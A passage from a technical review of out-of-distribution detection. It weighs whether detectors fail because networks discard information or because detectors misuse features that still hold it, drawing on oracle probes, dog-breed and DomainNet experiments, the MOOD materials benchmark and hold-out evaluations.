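Theorem 1 follows directly. If the means of two Gaussian classes, familiar or new, differ only in the covariate space, the converged classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both classes, however far apart the means are. In the example, a new class of dogs with its mean at (−2, 5) would produce the same distribution of outputs as cats.

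### Blind outputs and blind features

Theorem 1 concerns the classifier's output, but the input vectors still contain the difference between dogs and cats. Dogs at (−2, 5) and cats at (−2, 0) are five standard deviations apart, so an oracle with access to both coordinates would separate them with an AUROC of 0.9998. A Mahalanobis detector would do nearly as well, since the dogs' mean is at a squared distance of 25 from the nearest class.

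Applied to the last layer of a deep network, the theorem explains why detectors based on softmax probabilities or logits can fail to detect an outlier. It would give a ceiling for the penultimate features, which are that layer's inputs, only if the encoder also discarded the difference between cats and dogs.

Theorem 2 is Long and colleagues' attempt to go beyond linear classifiers. It divides the variables that describe an input into those that determine the correct label and the rest. Let $f$ be the output of the trained model and $c_j$ one of the variables that the label doesn't depend on. Inside a region where $c_j$ runs from $a$ to $b$, the sensitivity of the output to that variable has a limit:

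$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j}\right| \;\le\; \frac{4\,\varepsilon}{p_m\,P\,\kappa\,(b-a)^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the expected loss, $P$ is the share of ID inputs in the region, $p_m$ is the lowest density of $c_j$ there, and $\kappa$ converts differences in output into loss. As the loss approaches zero, so does the sensitivity. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\kappa = 1$ and $c_j$ is spread evenly over a range of width 2, so that $p_m = 0.5$, the limit is 0.02 in a region that contains all ID inputs. It is a hundred times weaker, at 2, in a region that contains only 1% of them.

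The theorem requires the variables to be statistically independent and the sensitivity to be constant across the region. Photographs routinely violate independence. For example, boats tend to appear on water. Long and colleagues describe the result as a conceptual extension of the linear case and say that it doesn't fully characterise the training of modern networks.

The theorem has two further limits for outlier detection. It again concerns outputs, so it does not show what the penultimate features retain, and it applies only where training data are plentiful. If a variable takes a value in outliers that it never took in training, $p_m$ is zero and the theorem gives no bound. A network may have learned to ignore every drawing style it was trained on and still respond strongly to a style that was absent from training.

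### Changing the labels and keeping the images

Long and colleagues first tested the linear theory on artificial vectors with four entries. The four ID classes had means of (±2, ±2, 2, 2), so only the first two entries distinguished them. After training a linear classifier, they measured how well three detectors that depend on its outputs or gradients separated new classes from the ID class with mean (2, 2, 2, 2). When a new class matched the ID class in the first two entries, the AUROC stayed between 0.495 and 0.516, even when the other two entries were both −2. When the first entry moved from 2 to 0, the AUROC rose to between 0.732 and 0.795.

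Those results confirm that the classifier's outputs can't separate the two distributions, but an oracle given all four entries could do so almost perfectly. The means (2, 2, 2, 2) and (2, 2, −2, −2) are 5.66 standard deviations apart, which puts the ceiling above 0.9999. Long and colleagues left out detectors that might exploit the feature space because the inputs here are the features, so using such detectors would be a kind of cheating.

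Their tests on photographs include detectors that use a deep network's features. In each test they trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, varying what the labels distinguished, and ran 15 detection methods on the same outliers.

The first of these tests uses the dog breeds of ImageNet-1k. Long and colleagues trained two networks on 100 breeds and kept the other 26 as outliers. One network learned the 100 breeds as separate classes, while the other learned them as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 non-dog classes. The main difference in their training on dogs was whether the labels distinguished the breeds.

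The second uses DomainNet, a collection of images labeled by both object and visual style, such as painting or clip art. One network learned to classify 300 kinds of object and another to classify five styles. The outliers were 50 new kinds of object in those five styles.

| What the labels distinguished | Outliers | AUROC across 15 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dog breeds | 26 unseen breeds | 0.589–0.765 |
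| "dog" and 99 other classes | 26 unseen breeds | 0.500–0.530 |
| 300 kinds of object | 50 unseen kinds | 0.631–0.758 |
| five visual styles | 50 unseen kinds | 0.493–0.524 |

When the breeds had separate labels, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.715 and 0.765, but none scored above 0.530 when the labels were merged. The pattern held across nine training runs with different random seeds and for three other random choices of breeds. With those other breeds, the ten post-hoc methods averaged between 0.482 and 0.519 on merged labels.

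This comparison is the best evidence for the view because it changes the labels but keeps the detectors the same. A formula poorly suited to one of the two networks might explain one low score, but is unlikely to explain 15 scores near chance. Even nearest neighbours, which works directly on the features, fell from 0.754 to 0.503 when the breeds were merged. But none of the 15 methods is an oracle, and Long and colleagues plot oracle scores for mismatched settings like this one without giving the values. The breed results therefore show that ordinary detectors failed to detect the difference, but only suggest that the features no longer contain it.

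A retraining experiment on ImageNet-1k comes closer to a direct test. Long and colleagues replaced each label with its parent category in ImageNet's tree of concepts and trained a network on the coarser labels. On the standard outlier sets, AUROC fell overall for both the oracle and the best detector, though they show the size of the drop only in a chart. An oracle learns from labelled outliers, so a badly chosen distance formula cannot explain its decline. Either the coarser labels led the encoder to keep less information, or what it kept became harder for a linear classifier to use.

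### Networks trained on one kind of image

General information about images is even less useful to a network that classifies tissue slides, because every image it learns from is a tissue slide. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues call a general kind of image, such as tissue slides, a domain, and argue that training on a single domain removes the features that identify it. In their example, knowing that an image is an X-ray helps to detect outliers but not to diagnose disease.

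Their proof uses mutual information. $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. They model training as the choice of a representation $z$ of the image $x$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y),$$

where $y$ is the label and $\beta$ sets the balance. The first term penalises every bit that the representation keeps, and the second rewards the bits that help to predict the label. Suppose that an image consists of two independent parts, $x_y$, which determines the class, and $x_d$, which identifies the domain. All representations that keep everything relevant to the label earn the same reward, so the winner among them is the one that keeps the fewest bits. With four equally common classes, two bits are enough. A representation that also recorded one bit of $x_d$ would need three and predict no better. The optimum therefore has $I(x_d;z) = 0$, which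 is complete collapse.

Ordinary training doesn't minimise this objective, because it rewards correct labels without explicitly penalising each bit kept. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not happen in practice. The proof also shares a weakness with Theorem 2. The loss is calculated only on tissue slides, so no training step rewards or penalises what the network does with a handwritten digit.

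For partial compression, Yang and colleagues turn to Fano's inequality, which links error rates to information. If two domains are equally common, any rule that guesses the domain from $z$ has an error rate $e$ that satisfies

$$-e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \;\ge\; 1 - I,$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that $z$ contains about the domain. With 0.1 bits, the error rate is at least 32%. An error rate of 5% requires at least 0.71 bits. The inequality can prove that information is present, but it can't prove that information is missing, because a bad rule may waste what it has. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their experiments don't directly measure the information or prove that it is zero.

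Those experiments cover 11 narrow collections, including tissue slides, satellite photographs, leaf diseases and playing cards. For each collection, Yang and colleagues held out a third of the classes as new classes from the same domain and trained on the rest. They did this for five random choices of held-out classes. They took further outliers from other domains, including handwritten digits, street numbers, textures and chest X-rays.

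The most informative comparison is between the frozen DinoV2 encoder and the same encoder after further training on the narrow labels, both with a nearest-neighbour detector. Averaged over ten of the collections (the eleventh had unusual outliers), the training raised FPR@95 from 0.9% to 25.4% on images from other domains and lowered it from 79.7% to 61.9% on new classes within the domain. As the view predicts, training on the narrow labels made the features better at separating classes and worse at recognising images from other domains.

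However, the results for colon tissue show that complete collapse did not occur. The first three rows below use the same fine-tuned ResNet-50. The ReAct detector clips unusually large feature values before computing logits.

| Detector (FPR@95, colon tissue as ID) | Chest X-rays | Handwritten digits | Textures | Average of eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum softmax probability | 3.3% | 38.2% | 96.1% | 53.0% |
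| ReAct | 41.0% | 45.7% | 74.2% | 61.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 16.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| nearest neighbours on untouched DinoV2 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Yang and colleagues open by presenting the 53% as a striking failure on handwritten digits, but their detailed results give 38.2% for digits and 53.0% as the average over all eight sets. They also cite ReAct's 41.0% on chest X-rays as proof that collapse affects neighbouring medical domains. With softmax probability, the same network accepted only 3.3% of those X-rays.

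The Mahalanobis row is hard to reconcile with the theory. That detector accepts 12.5% of the foreign images and rejects 5% of the tissue slides, for an average error of 8.75%. By Fano's inequality, the fine-tuned features must then contain at least 0.57 of the one bit needed to separate tissue from everything else. Most of the softmax detector's failure therefore came from how it used the features.

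### What networks keep without needing it

Critics of the view can object that real networks retain a great deal of information that their labels don't require. The clearest case is in Long and colleagues' own DomainNet results. They trained a network to name objects in five visual styles, then tested it on familiar objects in a sixth style, the crude line drawings of the Quickdraw collection. Style has no bearing on an object's name, so if the network had discarded style, detection methods applied to it should not have been able to distinguish these drawings from images in the training styles. All 15 methods could, with AUROCs between 0.751 and 0.938.

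Long and colleagues repeated the test with two other styles held out. Infograph consists of information graphics and Clipart of clip art.

| Held-out style | Mean AUROC of ten post-hoc methods | Softmax probability | Nearest neighbours | Object accuracy, familiar styles | Object accuracy, held-out style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw | 0.84 | 0.804 | 0.880 | 69.4% | 14.5% |
| Infograph | 0.71 | 0.762 | 0.827 | 73.9% | 21.9% |
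| Clipart | 0.52 | 0.530 | 0.737 | 70.8% | 61.7% |

Their explanation is that a new style can also disturb the cues for objects. A scribbled bicycle has no colour, shading or texture, so the features the network uses to recognise bicycles change too. The shift then lies partly inside the Semantic Difference Space, and the same change in features that makes the network misname the object lets the detector succeed. The accuracies fit this account. The network named few Quickdraw objects correctly and its detectors spotted them easily, while it named most Clipart objects correctly and its detectors missed most of them.

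The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. For a linear classifier, one can calculate $S$ from the class means and predict which outliers detectors will miss. For a deep network, Long and colleagues define the space through an ideal labelling function that nobody can write down. If a detector flags a new style, one can always conclude afterwards that the style lay inside the space.

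The Clipart results are stronger evidence against the strong form of the view, even though their average is close to chance. Softmax probability scored 0.530, as expected if the outputs ignore style, but nearest neighbours scored 0.737 on the features of the same networks. So the encoder kept information about style that the last layer barely used, and the true ceiling for that pair of datasets is at least about 0.74. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which allows features to carry information that the outputs ignore.

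In the dog experiment, Long and colleagues also tested their two networks on 20 classes of things that are not dogs. The network trained only on dog breeds was never trained to tell a dog from anything else, yet its AUROCs were between 0.934 and 0.980, compared with 0.615 to 0.817 for the network trained on dogs and 99 other classes. Part of the difference may come from the ID images, since a new object has more lookalikes among 99 assorted classes than among dogs. Long and colleagues add that images with no breed cues are easy to detect with a network trained to distinguish breeds.

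An outlier can thus be easy to detect simply because it lacks features that ID images have. For example, a detector can flag a ship because it has no muzzle, even if the network has learned nothing about ships. An unseen dog breed, however, has every feature that the merged class "dog" requires, so the remaining features don't distinguish it from familiar breeds. The claim that training has discarded the information is most convincing for outliers like this, which differ from a familiar class only in ways that the training labels treated as irrelevant.

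## The view that the detector is the weak part

On most of the standard outlier sets for ImageNet-1k, a linear oracle separates outliers from ID images almost perfectly, while post-hoc detectors do much worse with the same network. The features there contain most of the information a detector needs, but the detectors don't use it. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Long and colleagues, although their dog-breed experiments support the opposite one.

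### Oracles against detectors on ImageNet-1k

Long and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, ran ten post-hoc detectors on eight outlier sets and trained a separate linear oracle for each set. Five of the sets contain new classes. The other three contain only classes from the training data: ImageNet-V2 has new photographs gathered in the same way as the original test set, ImageNet-C has photographs with distortions such as noise and blur, and ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The table compares each oracle's AUROC with that of the best detector on that set.

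| Outlier set | Linear oracle | Best of ten detectors | Gap | Share of the detector's error that the oracle avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 0.968 | 0.772 | 0.196 | 86% |
| NINCO | 0.936 | 0.852 | 0.084 | 57% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.971 | 0.938 | 0.033 | 53% |
| Textures | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.018 | 72% |
| iNaturalist | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.019 | 90% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.987 | 0.862 | 0.125 | 91% |
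| ImageNet-R | 0.964 | 0.885 | 0.079 | 69% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.665 | 0.589 | 0.076 | 18% |

The last column is the gap divided by one minus the detector's AUROC. On SSB-hard, the best detector misranks 22.8% of the pairs of one outlier and one ID image, while the oracle misranks 3.2%. The oracle is a weighted sum of the features, so the information is not hard to extract once the weights are known. Replacing the linear oracle with a small neural network gave an AUROC of 0.986, which makes the gap slightly larger.

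A large gap means that the features contain a difference between outliers and ID images that none of the tested detectors captures. Long and colleagues recommend such benchmarks for further research and single out SSB-hard, where detectors fall far below the trend across the other sets. A small gap is harder to interpret without the scores. On iNaturalist both scores are close to 1, so there is little left to gain. On ImageNet-V2 even the oracle misranks a third of the pairs, so a new formula could achieve little with those features. That low score is not much of a problem, because ImageNet-V2 is meant to resemble the original data.

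The comparison favours the detectors because it uses the best of ten, chosen after the results are in. More importantly, it also favours the oracle, which is trained on half of the outlier set it has to detect. The gap therefore shows that a better rule exists, but not that anyone could find it from ID images alone. The rule also doesn't have to recognise new classes, since the oracle scores 0.987 on ImageNet-C, which has none.

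The oracle still has an error of 0.032 on SSB-hard. If that error is irreducible, then in a simple model where the outliers exactly copy some ID images, they would copy 6.4% of the ID images.

### Detectors that fail when the architecture changes

Long and colleagues repeated the audit with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, trained on the same classes. The oracle's scores hardly changed, but some detectors performed far worse. Two detectors in the table, ASH and SCALE, modify the features before computing logits. ASH removes the smaller values, while SCALE only rescales the features.

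| Method | iNaturalist, ResNet-50 | iNaturalist, ViT-B/16 | SSB-hard, ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 0.970 | 0.506 | 0.731 | 0.541 |
| SCALE | 0.979 | 0.691 | 0.772 | 0.552 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.872 | 0.961 | 0.715 | 0.727 |
| linear oracle | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.968 | 0.963 |

SCALE was the best detector on six of the eight sets with the ResNet-50, but on none with the transformer. On iNaturalist, ASH fell from near-perfect with the ResNet-50 to chance with the transformer. The oracle scored 0.997 on the transformer's features, which shows that they still separated plants from the ImageNet-1k classes, but ASH's method of scoring them no longer worked.

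The oracle's stability also suggests that the difficulty of SSB-hard doesn't come from a quirk of one network. Relative Mahalanobis, the best detector on SSB-hard with the transformer, still scored 0.236 below the oracle.

### Why uninformative directions hurt a distance

A distance adds up differences along every direction in feature space, whether or not outliers differ from ID inputs in that direction. For a single class, the Mahalanobis score is a plain sum once whitening has given every direction a variance of 1:

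$$s(x) = u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_d^2$$

Here $u_j$ is the whitened difference from the class mean along direction $j$. Suppose outliers are shifted by four standard deviations along the first direction and match the ID inputs in all the others. This shift reaches the detector in four steps.

1. The informative direction raises the average outlier score by $4^2 = 16$, however many other directions there are.
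2. Every uninformative direction adds 1 on average to the scores of outliers and ID inputs alike, so it doesn't help to separate them.
3. That contribution varies from input to input, with a variance of 2. In 768 directions, the number of features in ViT-B/16, the variances add up to 1,536 for ID inputs, a standard deviation of about 39.
4. The detector therefore has to find a difference of 16 in scores that vary by 39 for reasons unrelated to the outliers.

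An oracle can put all its weight on the first direction and reach an AUROC of 0.998. The Mahalanobis detector gives all directions equal weight, so its AUROC depends on how many there are.

| Directions in the sum | Oracle | Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 32 | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.998 | 0.69 |
| 768 | 0.998 | 0.61 |

In this example, the features contain almost all the information needed for detection and the Gaussian model of the ID data is exactly right, but the detector is barely better than chance. The detector can do even worse on real features if outliers vary less than ID inputs along some directions, because those directions lower the outliers' scores and make them look more familiar.

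### Choosing the directions with the outliers in hand

Li and colleagues measured how much of the Mahalanobis detector's error comes from such directions. They pooled the features of ID images and a set of outliers and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the detector the highest AUROC on that set. Because the procedure uses outliers to find the components and to decide how many to keep, it can diagnose the error but can't be deployed as a detection method.

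Let $A_{\text{all}}$ be the detector's AUROC with all features, $A_{\text{sel}}$ its AUROC with the selected components, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the AUROC of a linear oracle. The detector's error then has three parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{sel}} - A_{\text{all}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{sel}})}_{\text{other}} + \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}}$$

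The first two parts make up the reducible error. The first accounts for the average gain of more than ten percentage points across the two ResNets and two vision transformers. For the transformers, selecting components closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle, so the Mahalanobis formula worked almost as well as a trained linear classifier once it used the right directions.

"Irrelevant" is a loose name for the directions the procedure removes, because principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the pooled data vary along them, not by how well they separate outliers from ID images. A direction that separates the two groups widely tends to have a large pooled variance, which may be why the selection works. But the procedure can discard a useful direction with a small variance, so a more careful selection might do better.

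Two existing detectors are designed to reduce the same problem using only ID data. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training images, so that directions that carry little class information largely cancel out. ViM combines the logits with the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that with transformers, both methods improved little or not at all on the ordinary Mahalanobis detector and sometimes did worse. They helped more with ResNets, but oracle-selected components did best on every network.

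In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept all the features but changed the formula. Starting from the Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet-50, they gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the score into ordinary Euclidean distance. AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step even though the resulting Gaussian model described the ID features less and less well, so a more accurate description of the ID data can produce a worse detector. The Mahalanobis score whitens the features, which gives directions with little variation as much weight as any other, and on this pair of datasets this evidently hurt detection.

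Larger networks haven't removed the problem. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, up to the very large ViT-G/14 DINOv2, and tested six standard detectors on each. Even the best detector for each network scored below the oracle, and selecting components recovered much of the difference. But a selection that helped with one outlier set failed on others. The best components for ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse. This limits how far one can blame the detectors' designers, because they have no outliers to use in selecting components.

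### When two detectors fail together

The failure of several unrelated detectors can suggest that the features are at fault. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) makes this argument about surveillance video, where a detector learns from normal footage and flags unusual frames. When the training footage came from a different dataset than the test frames, the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.707 to 0.505, and that of a Mahalanobis detector from 0.704 to 0.497. The paper concludes that the problem is what the frozen features encode, not the distance measure.

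The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both detectors measure distance over all features and so share a weakness. In the example with 768 directions, uninformative features would also swamp a nearest-neighbour distance. Only a rule that can learn which directions matter, such as an oracle, can show whether the features contain a usable difference.

Some of the video results suggest that the detector was the weak part. In the worst combination of datasets, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.354. Reversing the sign of its score would give 0.646, so the features did contain some information about which frames were unusual. Unless the low AUROC was a sampling accident, the detector tended to rate unusual frames as more normal than the normal ones.

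### Materials science: the MOOD benchmark

The largest test comparing detectors with oracles comes from outside image classification. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) studied graph neural networks that represent a crystal as a network of atoms and predict one of its physical properties. Researchers use these predictions to choose materials for expensive simulations or experiments, so they often apply the networks to unfamiliar materials. The networks predict a single number, not a class, so detectors based on softmax probabilities can't be used.

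The benchmark combines five properties, four network designs and 15 rules for dividing materials into two groups. Six rules divide them by composition, such as whether a crystal contains oxygen, and nine by structure, such as whether it is cubic. The larger group supplies the ID data and the smaller group the outliers. After dropping groups of fewer than 50 materials, Yu and colleagues had 264 settings, and they trained the networks with three random seeds.

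All 15 post-hoc detectors tested, including nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis variants and ViM without its logit term, performed close to chance, with mean AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.531. The best was cosine similarity, which compares the direction of a feature vector with that of its closest match in the training set. Even its AUROC exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of settings.

Some of the new groups were no harder for the networks to predict, but this seems to explain only part of the detectors' poor performance. Prediction error was higher on outliers than on ID materials in only 153 of the 264 settings, and averaging over those settings alone raised cosine similarity's AUROC to just 0.549. Its AUROC did tend to increase with the size of the rise in error.

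Yu and colleagues also trained two oracles in every setting, a linear probe and a small neural network. Averaged over all settings, the oracles scored 0.543 and 0.542, little better than the detectors. The averages for each property were more informative.

| Predicted property | Settings | Linear probe | Mean of 15 detectors | Cosine similarity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refractive index | 56 | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | method bottleneck |
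| shear modulus | 60 | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | method bottleneck |
| bulk modulus | 60 | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | encoder bottleneck |
| formation energy of perovskites | 36 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | encoder bottleneck |
| phonon frequency | 52 | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | encoder bottleneck |

(The two moduli measure how strongly a material resists changes of shape and of volume. Perovskites are a family of crystals, and phonons are vibrations of a crystal's atoms.)

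A property gets the label "encoder bottleneck" if the linear probe's mean AUROC is below 0.55, which suggests that the features lack the information. It gets the label "method bottleneck" if the probe reaches 0.55 and beats the average detector by at least 0.05, which suggests that the detectors miss information the features contain. If the probe reaches 0.55 but leads by less than 0.05, the label is "mixed".

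To check that the probes had found real differences, Yu and colleagues compared each linear probe with probes trained on shuffled labels. For refractive index and shear modulus, 16 settings each passed this permutation test at the 1% level, regardless of seed. For the other three properties, at most one setting did, about as many as chance would produce. Using the small neural network as a more flexible oracle didn't change the conclusion, since it never scored above 0.629 in the settings with an encoder bottleneck.

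### What the averages hide

The method-bottleneck label depends on comparing the probe with the average detector. The probe's lead shrinks to 0.031 for refractive index and 0.040 for shear modulus when it is compared with cosine similarity, the best single detector. Both leads are below the 0.05 cutoff, so both properties become "mixed", as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The encoder-bottleneck labels don't change because they depend only on the probe.

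The stricter comparison, against the best detector, is fairer because nobody has to deploy an average one. But averaging over all settings understates the probe's lead in those where the features contain a detectable difference. Only 16 of the 56 refractive-index settings passed the permutation test. If the probe has no lead in the other 40, an average lead of 0.031 means a lead of about 0.11 in those 16. The same calculation gives 0.15 for shear modulus. So even the best detector probably misses much of the detectable difference in these settings.

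The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.97 in eight settings, seven of which divided materials by whether they contained oxygen or a halogen. Yu and colleagues also describe a cluster of settings in which the probe scored between 0.7 and 1.0 while cosine similarity stayed near 0.5 or 0.6. But the probe scored at most 0.53 on splits that separated purely metallic materials from the rest. The mean of 0.60 combines a minority of settings in which the features separate the groups well with a majority in which the probe scores near chance, so it doesn't describe a typical setting. Yu and colleagues themselves warn against uniform averaging.

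Their explanation for the encoder bottlenecks resembles the argument that training discards information irrelevant to the task. Refractive index depends heavily on which elements a crystal contains, so a network that predicts it has to represent composition. Bulk modulus depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it without representing the individual elements. Each split is a fixed rule about the crystal, so the raw input always determines the correct answer and its ceiling is 1. A true ceiling near 0.5 for the features would therefore mean that the encoder had lost almost everything relevant to the split.

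The benchmark's own prediction errors give some reason to doubt that this happened. For shear modulus, a network called ALIGNN had a mean error of 0.071 on ID materials and 0.266 on outliers in the halide split. For bulk modulus, the errors in the same split were 0.060 and 0.059, as if the outliers weren't unfamiliar at all. Physics might explain that difference, but it can't explain two other patterns:

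- The "cubic" and "high space group" rules both select space groups 195 to 230, so they should produce identical splits. For shear modulus, ALIGNN's error on the outliers was 0.119 under one rule and 0.081 under the other.
- The oxygen and nitrogen rules should produce different splits of the perovskites. Two of the four networks had exactly the same ID and outlier errors under both, to four decimal places.

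Some of the groups may therefore not match their descriptions. If a group were effectively a random sample of the materials, every probe and detector would score about 0.5 on it, no matter how much information the encoder had kept. The near-chance scores behind this benchmark's encoder bottlenecks are therefore weaker evidence of lost information than they seem. The high probe scores are more reliable, because mixed-up groups would be very unlikely to produce an AUROC of 0.97.

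### Different pairs, different causes

Both views can be right, because each ceiling is specific to one representation and one pair of datasets. With SSB-hard and a ResNet-50, the linear oracle's error is 86% lower than the best detector's, so the detectors are the main problem. With unseen dog breeds and a network that learned all dogs as one class, lost information is the more plausible cause of error.

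The two causes can also occur together. On NINCO, the best detector for the ResNet-50 has an error of 0.148. The linear oracle's error is 0.084 lower, at 0.064, so neither a better formula nor a better encoder would remove all the error on its own.

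## The view that the ceiling cannot be reached without knowing the outliers

The linear oracle that reached an AUROC of 0.968 on SSB-hard was trained on half of that dataset. It may have learned what unfamiliar images have in common, or only what SSB-hard images look like, and testing it on the other half can't show which. Either way, the score is a valid result about the features. But if the oracle learned only what SSB-hard images look like, a post-hoc detector has no way to find the same rule.

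On this view, much of the gap between detectors and oracles exists because designers of detectors don't know which outliers will arrive, so a better formula would not necessarily close it.

### Holding out a whole outlier set

Lee and Kang measured how much of an oracle's advantage survives when the outliers come from a new collection. They split the ID test images into halves A and B, and each outlier set into two halves as well. They then trained the same kind of classifier in two ways:

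- Under the "within" protocol, it learns from A and one half of the target outlier set.
- Under the "hold-out" protocol, it learns from A and one half of every other outlier set.

Both protocols test on B and the remaining half of the target set, so the classifier never trains on its test images. The protocols differ only in where the training outliers come from.

For ImageNet-1k they used 11 public networks and the five standard outlier sets. For CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, they trained six architectures with three random seeds each and used six outlier sets, including handwritten digits and house numbers.

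Their baseline, VarRatio, uses no outliers at all. With $d_c$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, it is

$$\log \min_c d_c - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c,$$

which is high when an image is far from its nearest class and about equally far from all the others.

| AUROC, averaged over networks | ImageNet-1k, within | ImageNet-1k, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
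| VarRatio (no outliers) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| linear fit on 13 summary statistics | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| linear fit on all whitened features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |
| neural network on all whitened features | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.745 |

The linear fit on all whitened features is a linear oracle. On ImageNet-1k it beats VarRatio by 0.098 when trained on the target outlier set, but by only 0.025 when trained on the other four, so it loses about three quarters of its advantage. On CIFAR-100 it loses the whole advantage, and when trained on five other outlier sets it does 0.061 worse than a score that uses no outliers.

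The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet-1k, the linear fit's FPR@95 rises from 5.0% to 35.3% when the target set is new, compared with 41.7% for VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, compared with 72.7% for VarRatio.

SSB-hard shows the largest drop on ImageNet-1k, at 0.151, and OpenImage-O the smallest, at 0.028. SSB-hard is also where Long and colleagues found the widest gap between oracle and detectors, so that gap is weaker evidence against the detectors than it appears. But part of the drop may simply come from the loss of training data, because SSB-hard supplies 56% of the ImageNet outlier images, and without it the only near outliers left for training are the few thousand in NINCO.

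These results don't limit detectors in general. A different fitting method might generalize better to new outliers, as Lee and Kang acknowledge, and a better post-hoc score could exceed 0.917 on ImageNet-1k without using any outliers.

### What the oracle learns about a collection

To test whether too many parameters explained the difference between the two protocols, Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary statistics as input and increased the classifier from 13 parameters to about 540,000. The difference grew only from 0.019 to 0.036. Changing the input had a much larger effect.

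An ImageNet-1k image has 1,000 class distances. Lee and Kang gave a linear classifier these distances either in a fixed class order or sorted from smallest to largest. The numbers are the same, but sorting hides which class each distance belongs to.

Suppose the four classes are "dog", "cat", "truck" and "bus". A wolf might have squared distances of 5, 9, 30 and 30 to these classes, in that order, and a van might have 30, 30, 5 and 9. A classifier trained on wolves with these lists can learn that images near "dog" are suspicious, but that rule doesn't help it detect vans. Sorting the distances turns both lists into 5, 9, 30, 30, so whatever the classifier learns from wolves applies equally to vans.

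| Form of the distances | ImageNet-1k, within | ImageNet-1k, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorted by size | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.869 | 0.800 |
| in class order | 0.984 | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.761 |

The drop from within to hold-out was larger for the class-ordered distances on all 17 architectures. The extra loss must come from knowing the classes, since the two versions have the same length, contain the same numbers and use the same fitting method.

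Sorting can't raise the ceiling, though it can lower it, because the sorted list is computed from the class-ordered one. The sorted distances do worse on both benchmarks when the classifier has trained on the target set. On CIFAR-100, however, they do better on new outlier sets, so choosing a representation by its oracle score could make a deployed detector worse.

On ImageNet-1k, the class-ordered distances performed slightly better even under the hold-out protocol. Lee and Kang treat this ranking as unstable because it reversed when they held the penalty on large weights constant instead of tuning it.

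They call the lost part of the gain "dataset identity". The difference between the protocols measures everything specific to one outlier set, including its subject matter, though the name may suggest only trivial cues such as file compression. The wolves in the example are close to "dog" because wolves look like dogs.

### Why the loss depends on an angle

Lee and Kang derive a formula for the loss of a linear score. Assume that the ID features and the features of every outlier set have the same covariance, and rescale the space so that this covariance is the identity. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the mean of the ID features to the mean of the features in outlier set $t$.

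A linear score multiplies each feature vector by a weight vector $w$. Its average is higher for outliers by $w^\top\Delta_t$, and its standard deviation within each cloud is $\|w\|$. The separation in units of that standard deviation is

$$d' = \frac{w^\top \Delta_t}{\|w\|}.$$

If the scores are Gaussian, the same calculation as in the earlier example with two bell curves gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

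With examples from set $t$, the best choice is to point $w$ along $\Delta_t$ itself, which gives $d' = \|\Delta_t\|$. With examples from the other sets only, the fit points $w$ along their average displacement $\bar\Delta$. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between $\bar\Delta$ and $\Delta_t$, the separation falls to $\|\Delta_t\|\cos\theta_t$. The loss is the difference:

$$d'_{\text{within}} - d'_{\text{hold-out}} = \|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

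For a displacement of length 3, training on the target set gives an AUROC of $\Phi(3/\sqrt2) = 0.983$. Across the networks and inputs that Lee and Kang tested on ImageNet-1k, the cosine averaged 0.42 for inputs that reveal class identity. At that value, $d'$ falls to 1.26 and the AUROC to about 0.81. For inputs that hide class identity, the cosine averaged 0.91, which would give a $d'$ of 2.73 and an AUROC of 0.973. However, hiding class identity usually also shortens the displacement, which lowers the AUROC even when the target set is available for training.

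The cosine can also be negative. In the earlier example with one feature and outlier sets at +2 and −2, it is −1. A linear score fitted to the first set has an AUROC of 0.921 on that set. Its AUROC on the second set is 0.079 because it ranks those outliers as more familiar than the ID inputs.

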